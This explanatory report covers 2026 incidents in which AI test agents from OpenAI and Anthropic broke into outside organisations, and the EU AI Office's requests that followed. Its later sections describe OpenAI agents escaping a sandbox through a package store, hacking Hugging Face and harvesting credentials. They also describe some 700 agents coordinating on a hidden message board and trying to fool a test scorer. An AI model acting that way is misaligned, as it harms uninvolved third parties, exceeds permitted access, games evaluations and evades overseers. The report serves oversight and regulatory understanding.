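# The OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity-test incidents behind the EU AI Office's 2026 information requests

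## AI agents in cybersecurity tests, and who supervises their makers in the EU

In July 2026 two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that AI agents they were testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of outside organisations. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that Anthropic's models got into three other organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that the Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) led with the legal question these cases raise,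 whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape while their makers are still testing them.

An AI agent is an AI model that has been given tools and a goal, and that acts over many steps without a person directing each one. A chatbot waits for a new message after each answer, while an agent running on the same model can enter a command on a computer, read the output, use it to choose the next command, and continue this way for hours. What an agent can do depends largely on its tools. A model with no command line and no network connection can describe a break-in but cannot carry one out.

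A cybersecurity evaluation tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. This skill is equally useful to people who defend networks and people who attack them, and developers must let a model try these tasks to learn how capable it is. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the aim as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before the systems are widely used. European rules are another reason to test. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for the most capable models names four risks that developers must always assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

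### How a test works, and what containment means

Some tests give the model a single problem, such as finding the flaw in one web page. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 95 of these narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Other tests use a cyber range, an imitation network that the agent has to work through machine by machine. One of the institute's ranges simulates a 32-step break-in at a company. Evaluators run a range several times because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, a score that newer models have since passed.

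Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved towards ranges because the public puzzles it had adapted until then lacked realism, had limited complexity and poorly represented defenders monitoring a network. The institute's own ranges mix operating systems, follow realistic network layouts and include defensive software. However, more realistic ranges also contain fewer signs that a machine is part of an exercise.

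Whatever the format, evaluators must first set a goal, often to bring back a piece of data as proof. They also build the target machines, commonly as virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer), choose the agent's tools, and decide which network connections to allow, from none to the open internet. They log what the agent does so that somebody can review a run afterwards or stop it midway. The test environment, or sandbox, is the closed-off set of computers in which the test should stay. Containment means keeping the effects of the agent's actions inside the sandbox. A containment failure is an event in which the agent acts on systems outside it, whether the agent broke through a barrier or somebody wrongly gave it access.

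In a hypothetical test, evaluators put a text file containing the sentence "the heron sleeps at noon" on a mock server and instruct an agent on a neighbouring virtual machine to report that sentence. The agent has a command line. The network settings should let it reach only the mock server, and a log records every command.

If the agent guesses the mock server's password, opens the file and reports the sentence, it has broken in, but entirely inside the test. The agent also stays inside the test if it crashes the mock server or gives up.

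If the agent gets around the network limit and finds the sentence in the answer sheet on an evaluator's office computer, it has left the test environment, even if it read only one file and damaged nothing. The agent can also leave without breaking a barrier if an evaluator mistypes a network setting and outside addresses respond. It might then log in to a stranger's server that looks like a plausible place for the file, and the stranger would have good reason to complain.

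The agent may submit the correct sentence after leaving the test environment, and a scoring program that checks only the sentence would record a success. Evaluators therefore can't use the score to detect a containment failure. They have to depend on the network limits and on a person or program reading the log.

On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at UK AISI, the British institute, flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the log of the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had already proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the affected machines.

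The institute said no model had escaped, in a statement quoted by CyberScoop. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that model companies normally use to block hacking requests. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. The distinction between escaping and using permitted access is fair and matters for assigning blame, but it matters less to the people who run the GitHub project, who had not agreed to take part in the test.

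The word "rogue", which appears in much of the press coverage, is also disputed. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) recounts that some observers asked why evaluators should be surprised that models hacked into real systems when the goal could well involve hacking. They have a point about the hacking itself, but less of one about the choice of target, since an instruction to break into a mock server doesn't extend to anyone else's server.

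### The AI Act's category for the most capable models

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The part relevant to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic covers general-purpose AI models, which display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

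The Act puts extra safety duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the companies that develop these models and place them on the market. A risk is systemic if it comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

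According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can fall into the category in two ways. It can have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also designate a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at that point that the model does not belong in the category. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

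artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* has the full text of those extra duties. In plain words, the provider must:

1. evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to bring out dangerous behaviour), and document that testing;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU, including risks that stem from the model's development;
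3. keep track of serious incidents, which are events causing certain harms that the Act lists, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies;
4. give the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on adequate cybersecurity protection, for instance against theft.

The first duty requires work such as testing a model's ability to hack. So OpenAI and Anthropic were doing something the Act generally wants developers to do when their agents got out, and the complaint against them can only be about how they did it. An agent that attacks other people's servers seems to fit best under the second duty, and also under the third if the harm is serious enough. The fourth is mainly about protecting the model itself. Whether any of the four duties binds a company before a model goes on the market is disputed, because the Act's definition excludes models used for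 research, development or prototyping before then.

Article 55 is short, and companies have to guess much of what words like "adequate" require. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts prepared, supplies the detail. It was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and that Meta has not signed any of the code.

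A company that has signed the Code can point to its adherence to show that it meets its duties, while any other provider has to show that it has adequate means of its own, which the Commission assesses. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle", and in it signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. Both companies accepted this text, so the AI Office can hold them to it.

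### The AI Office and the start of enforcement

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, which is why news reports name either one for the same step.

The AI Office is small for the job. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 for those two teams, one fewer than the official's figures. Virkkunen had earlier told parliament in a written reply that the safety team had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Chloé Touzet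 of the campaign group SaferAI said only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which would fit if she counted the compliance team but not the safety team.

Reports also differ on when the office will get more staff. McNeil wrote at the end of July that the EU was expanding it by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares described the same 38 posts as a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis expected about 40 openings during 2027. The later date looks right, which would mean the office has been handling the summer's incidents with roughly the staff it had before them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

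The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. (Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.) During that first year, the office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines and other sanctions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and announces a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations.

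The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the dialogues remain the "first tool of choice" and that the formal powers are for cases in which talking is not sufficient. Still, the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, only three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

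OpenAI made its disclosure in July, and Anthropic followed on 31 July, two days before the EU's enforcement powers began. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms in Europe, complained to Soares that Europe had so far said nothing about the first autonomous intrusion on record.

The AI Office can get technical advice from the Scientific Panel, which can also formally alert the office to systemic risks. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms. The Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how far people can still monitor what new models do, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves.

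## What the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither the AI Office nor the two companies have published the letters. Outsiders know their content only from Henna Virkkunen's speeches and interviews, press reports, and a short account by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. According to Mätzler, the first letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests.

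Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* all drew on the same Euronews article of 14 October, so a claim that appears in all four may have a single origin. Constantin, writing for the technology site The Next Web, noted that the site had not verified the Euronews report. But Constantin also consulted the text of Virkkunen's speeches, which are the strongest evidence of what the AI Office asked.

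### The three topics

Virkkunen gave the shortest list of subjects on 14 October, in a speech at the International AI Summit in Dublin that the Commission published as SPEECH/26/2150. She said the AI Office had sent requests on issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She had given more detail on 9 October in her opening remarks to the AI Office's Scientific Panel (SPEECH/26/2148). She had also described the requests in an August interview, on which Euractiv based *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

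In August she explained the security topic mostly in terms of theft. She said the EU wanted to make sure that the labs had good cybersecurity, protected the physical infrastructure behind their models well, and above all could stop people or an AI from stealing a model. In October, as Constantin reported, she said the topic included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

An agent attacking an outside server is a different danger from someone stealing the model. During such an attack, the model usually keeps running on the company's own computers and sends out only commands. A thief who takes the files of numbers that make up the model can run it anywhere, without the company's filters or logs. An AI could in principle do this by copying its own files to an outside machine, which is presumably why Virkkunen mentioned AI alongside people. The public accounts of the letters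 don't suggest that the AI Office thinks this happened in the summer.

Virkkunen spoke of aims rather than particular documents, so what follows is an inference about what a good reply needs. On theft, a company would need to show who can copy the model's files and how it guards the machines that hold them. On containment, it would need to show which network connections a test environment allows, who can change them, and how staff check them before a run starts. Evidence that the barriers are strong would not rule out a connection that somebody had opened by mistake.

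Virkkunen told Euractiv that the AI Office wants to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company. Access matters because an evaluator limited to the public version of a model will see it refuse many hacking tasks, and may learn little about what it could do with the filters off. A company could answer the question about access by listing who tested which version, for how long and with what restrictions. The question about recommendations is harder to answer in writing, since the company would need to show what it changed as a result, or explain why it changed nothing.

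The AI Office would probably have asked about access to models even if no agent had escaped. The Next Web reported that the Commission had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament before the summer that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the AI Office's powers took effect in August.

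The questions on monitoring concern how the developer watches what people do with models that are already public. A company might describe how it detects a customer using its model to break into networks, how quickly a person looks at the alert, and when it closes the account. Monitoring is the topic least related to the summer's incidents, in which the attacks came from the companies' own tests. It is also the topic on which a provider would find it hardest to argue that the AI Act does not apply, because the models are on the market.

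Together, the three topics look more like a general inspection than an inquiry into particular break-ins. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, reports a 9 October interview in which Virkkunen defended the AI Act against the charge that it was already out of date. She said lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, input from outside experts and continued monitoring. Her list is close to the three topics. Mätzler gives a similar impression of the letters. The AI Office expected providers to have checked before August whether their models fell under the rules, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk then received additional questions about their duties under Article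 55.

### Questions about the break-ins themselves

Other reports describe a more specific request. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December in which people familiar with the matter said the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had hit any organisations based in the EU. Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, wrote that the AI Office was demanding detailed information about security incidents in cybersecurity tests. Punto Informatico also said the request concerned the incidents that the two companies' agents had caused.

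A company could fully address Virkkunen's three topics by describing its current test environments, outside evaluators and monitoring, without disclosing what happened in July, such as which servers an agent had entered and for how long. If the AI Office wanted to reconstruct the break-ins, it had to ask about them directly.

The question about EU organisations also matters legally. A Commission official, quoted by Euronews and then by Punto Informatico, linked the AI Act's application to a model leaving its test environment and affecting the EU market, though lawyers dispute that reading. An intrusion at an EU company would therefore help the Commission more than the same intrusion at a US company. Punto Informatico wrote that agents from several developers and evaluators had attacked sites in Europe and elsewhere, but did not say whose agents had attacked the European sites. Bloomberg's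 sources said the Commission still wanted to find this out.

Virkkunen's public remarks and Bloomberg's report are consistent with each other. The AI Office may have put general and specific questions in one letter, and Virkkunen may have preferred to discuss the general ones in public, or the office may have sent the specific questions separately. The general topics are much better established than the specific questions because Virkkunen described them on the record, while Bloomberg's sources are unnamed and Stegmüller's summary gives no detail about individual questions.

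### Who received the letters, and why reports name these two

On 26 August, Virkkunen would not tell Euractiv which companies had received a request. She confirmed only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

Virkkunen made the names public on 9 October, when she told the German press agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The interview was for the European Newsroom, a network of news agencies. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) carried the news that day, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) followed with a longer version three days later. The Reuters story of 9 October still said that the Commission had not identified the companies, so she seems to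 have told one interviewer more than the other. Constantin noted that she named neither company in Dublin the next week. Some reports suggest that she announced the names there, but the names in those reports came from Euronews.

Both companies had disclosed break-ins by 31 July. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said that day they were in talks with both companies about the incidents. From the Commission's point of view, the two cases were essentially alike because in each, a company had set an agent a task in a test and the agent had attacked outsiders. Inside IT gives the same background for the requests.

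Anthropic received a request over separate incidents of its own, not over the Hugging Face break-in, which was OpenAI's. A quick reader of some headlines might think otherwise. Stegmüller's headline, for example, put the Hugging Face hack next to the names of both companies.

The Commission prefers dialogue to formal powers. According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin and Bot Mutiny, it went beyond talks because both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. Neither account says what the documents were or what they lacked. They may have lacked detail, since a company that writes up its own incident chooses what to include, while a formal request lets the AI Office choose the questions. The claim rests on a single source, though it fits the sequence of talks in July and formal letters later.

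Virkkunen told dpa that competition was hard and that she saw a clear danger that companies under pressure would put products on the market without enough testing. This concern applies to the whole industry, not just OpenAI and Anthropic. She thought the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, but she also warned about biological weapons and about terrorists getting hold of powerful models. Asked about industry warnings that AI might wipe out humanity, she said these could be part of the marketing, but that a company shouldn't sell a system it calls very dangerous.

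Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, several Chinese companies had to provide information, Inside IT reported, citing the dpa interview. Virkkunen confirmed this to Reuters, adding that the most capable models came from the United States and China. She told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. None of these accounts links the Chinese companies to an escaped agent, so their inclusion is good evidence that the AI Office chose recipients at least partly by how capable their models were.

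According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the panel about cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had lost control of agents. It is not publicly known whether Google DeepMind or Meta received a letter. It would be a little strange if Meta had not, since it has not signed the Code of Practice and the Commission has to assess its safety measures individually. But Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send the request to every provider, because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them in the preceding months. Google DeepMind or Meta could have been among those providers.

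Press reports single out OpenAI and Anthropic mainly because the Commission did. Virkkunen named them in October, and in December a Commission spokesperson confirmed that both had replied. They were also the easiest companies to write about, because they had admitted break-ins and their products were well known. None of this shows that the AI Office asked them harder questions than it asked others or considers them less careful.

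A separate set of requests concerned copyright. Euractiv reported that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Reuters used that figure for the safety requests instead, and Inside IT used it for both subjects combined, so it is not a reliable count of the companies that had to answer questions about security.

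### August or October

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs then, or only in October, is less clear. The public record gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials say they are in talks with both companies | Foo |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests | Mätzler |
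| 26 August | Euractiv publishes Virkkunen's description of the requests, without names | Euractiv |
| 9 October | German media report that the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic | dpa-AFX |
| 9 October | Virkkunen describes the first requests to the Scientific Panel | Constantin |
| 14 October | Virkkunen mentions the requests in Dublin, and Euronews reports on the two companies | Constantin |
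| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is assessing both companies' replies | Stanciuc |

Several details suggest that the requests Virkkunen described in October were sent in August. She listed the same topics that she had given Euractiv in August: protection of the models, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of public use. She also told the Scientific Panel that she was talking about the first requests, which Mätzler dates to 24 August. On the day she named the two companies, she told Reuters that she was already assessing responses. Inside IT treated the names as new information about requests that the Commission had confirmed earlier, and did not report a new set of letters.

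The timing in August also fits. *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says* (Borak, 2026) reports that on the Monday when the letters went out, Virkkunen spoke publicly about how the AI Act protects against hostile actors who want to exploit AI. Her explanation to Euractiv that week, which emphasized stolen models, reflected the same concern. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made their disclosures by then, so the AI Office could have included both companies in its first mailing.

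Stanciuc wrote that the Commission sent both companies requests in October. However, the sentence links to Constantin's article of 17 October, which describes the first requests but doesn't say they were sent that month. Stanciuc may have confused the month the story broke with the month the requests were sent. Alternatively, Stanciuc may have taken the date from Bloomberg, whose sources could know it, in which case it deserves more weight.

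Punto Informatico also implies a date in October by saying that the AI Office sent the requests on the Scientific Panel's advice. That advice can't have come from the special meeting on 9 October, because Virkkunen described the requests in her opening remarks, before the experts had discussed anything, and dpa-AFX reported the same day that the Commission had already demanded the information. The panel may have advised the AI Office earlier, but that advice wouldn't show that the requests were sent in October.

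A better argument for an October date is Virkkunen's remark in August that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic had been in talks with the Commission since July at the latest. The AI Office may have left them out at first and written to them later, after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily inadequate. The Euronews account would fit this sequence well, but it would also fit letters in August, since more than three weeks passed between the talks that Foo reported and the first mailing.

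Bloomberg's description of the questions weakly supports the same interpretation. Questions about particular breaches and about victims in the EU are not among the three topics, and could belong to a later letter. The Commission was also still assessing the two companies' replies in December, more than three months after 24 August. That would be a long time to assess answers to a first questionnaire, though perhaps not for an office of this size reading replies from several companies.

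The requests that Virkkunen described were probably sent in August, with the names becoming public in October. The AI Office may have sent a further request about the break-ins, but no report says that either company received two. Reuters did mention another round of questions after the safety requests, but according to Dunya News those dealt with transparency and copyright.

### A request is not yet a formal investigation

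Euronews wrote in its article summary that the EU "is investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's headline repeated this, citing Euronews, and Punto Informatico wrote that the Commission had opened an "indagine" (investigation). But in December, according to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

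Both descriptions can be defended, because "investigation" has an everyday meaning and a procedural one. In the everyday sense, an authority is investigating a company when it demands documents to check whether the company follows the law. In EU procedure, the term applies later, from the opening of proceedings, which the detailed rules treat as a separate step. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* presents these rules, which entered into force on 10 August, two weeks before the first letters. They also regulate what happens after proceedings open, including the company's access to the file and its written observations on the Commission's preliminary findings.

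A request for information contains questions for a company to answer, without any findings against it. The AI Office may take no further action if the reply satisfies it. In formal proceedings, the Commission pursues a suspected breach and can ultimately impose a fine. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies, which implies that it had not yet done so. The October headlines were therefore too strong if readers took them to mean that an official case existed.

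Companies have a legal duty to supply what the Commission formally asks for, Euractiv explained. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a new request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine. This may be what "simple" means in the title that Mätzler quotes. In EU competition law, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without being fined, although it can be fined for a misleading answer, and the Commission needs a formal decision to compel a reply. The AI Office may not use the word in exactly this way, and Inside IT described the requests to the Chinese companies as binding.

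Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web in August that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own". She said that being based in the US offers no protection, and that non-EU providers must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission could therefore fine OpenAI or Anthropic for describing an incident misleadingly, without first proving that the incident itself broke the AI Act.

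## How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's later accounts of the Hugging Face break-in correct its earlier ones. OpenAI (2026) made a short first disclosure on 21 July and added to it on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August, OpenAI released a 38-page technical report and a summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face had already published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. A detailed timeline followed later that month.

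The main outside investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also from 26 August. METR is a research group that evaluates AI models. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, along with the messages the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its remedies were adequate.

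### The test and the two models

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI uses the results to choose a model's safeguards before release. To measure the upper limit of the models' ability, it switched off the filters its products use to block hacking requests.

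The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install packages (ready-made software components) through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages.

One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The other was a research prototype of similar size that only a few OpenAI employees used. OpenAI had trained the prototype for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

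In its first disclosure, OpenAI called the prototype a "pre-release model", which suggested that it planned to release it. A week later the company said it had never intended to do so. The difference matters for the dispute over whether the AI Act covers models that are still being tested. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model on sale, also did some of the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, one executed code on a Hugging Face production server, which runs part of the company's live service, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Both agents ran without the filters that paying customers encounter.

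### The break-in and its discovery

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and around this time an internal team notices disallowed access | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue | OpenAI |
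| 4–7 July | Agent activity knocks out the store; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI |
| 9 July | Agents take over an application belonging to a customer of Modal | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | METR |
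| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation there | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | OpenAI |

The agents broke out of the test environment. OpenAI says they exploited previously unknown flaws in the package store, so the escape did not result from staff opening a connection by mistake.

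Fortune (2026) dated the hack to 9 July, while OpenAI puts the first successful access to Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, probably explains the difference. It covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, but according to Hugging Face the agents spent only about two and a half days inside its systems. The earliest actions were presumably searches and failed attempts.

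By the end, the agents had run code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's computing clusters. They had also collected credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge new code, but none of it reached the live service.

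Hugging Face gave a more modest account in its 16 July disclosure. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and said it was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. OpenAI's technical report partly answers that question. The agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account and placed some private material, part of it encrypted, in public repositories.

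"Limited" seems a fair description of the data the agents took, but it fits the access they gained less well, because an attacker intent on damage could have done far more with the same credentials.

The second affected party was a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer was running CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym, and the agents used the customer's application as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). OpenAI agrees on both points in its report, which does not name the customer.

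On 28 July, OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two. The relay account may be the Modal customer's, so the four accounts may not all belong to additional victims. OpenAI added that agents had entered "a few accounts" during other evaluations.

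### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face caught the attack without OpenAI's help when an AI system that sorts its security alerts linked several signals. The company then closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines. When its staff tried to analyse the attack log with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender submitting attack data from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model they could run on their own computers.

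Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face locked them out. METR found that a large share of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, ended together at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so if one of its systems ended the runs, it did so for an unrelated reason.

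On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents were gaining administrator rights. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructed this exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August.

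OpenAI's first disclosure said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but it could mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI caught the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

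### How some 700 agents worked together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents and intended each to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found the message board in the package store, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents divided the work. One agent with a lot of computing time left sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents recruited others that had little computing time left, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the group useful information.

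But the cooperation often broke down. In one message that OpenAI published, an agent complained that another agent was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

The figure of 700 counts every agent that contributed to the attack, not separate break-ins. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined in.

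METR's researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too much to read themselves, so they left much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no case of its analysis agents lying but could not rule it out. It estimates that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, so missing agents are unlikely to change the total much, though misclassified ones could.

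### Why the agents did it

In July, OpenAI said that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. The Decoder, reporting on Hugging Face's analysis, wrote that the goal was to steal test solutions rather than solve the tasks.

METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They could already get the answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved that way, so they started looking for a general method of fooling the scorer.

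OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. An agent could have submitted the flag it already had and received full marks, so the attack could not have improved its score.

OpenAI's August summary accepts much of this. It says that many agents continued to attack Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag because of what they assumed about the scorer. But it also lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, and the technical report gives that explanation too. In both explanations the agents were trying to get a passing score on the test, but METR's better fits the agents that already had their flags. The 700 agents may not all have had the same motive, though. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then cited the goal of finding a solution.

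OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

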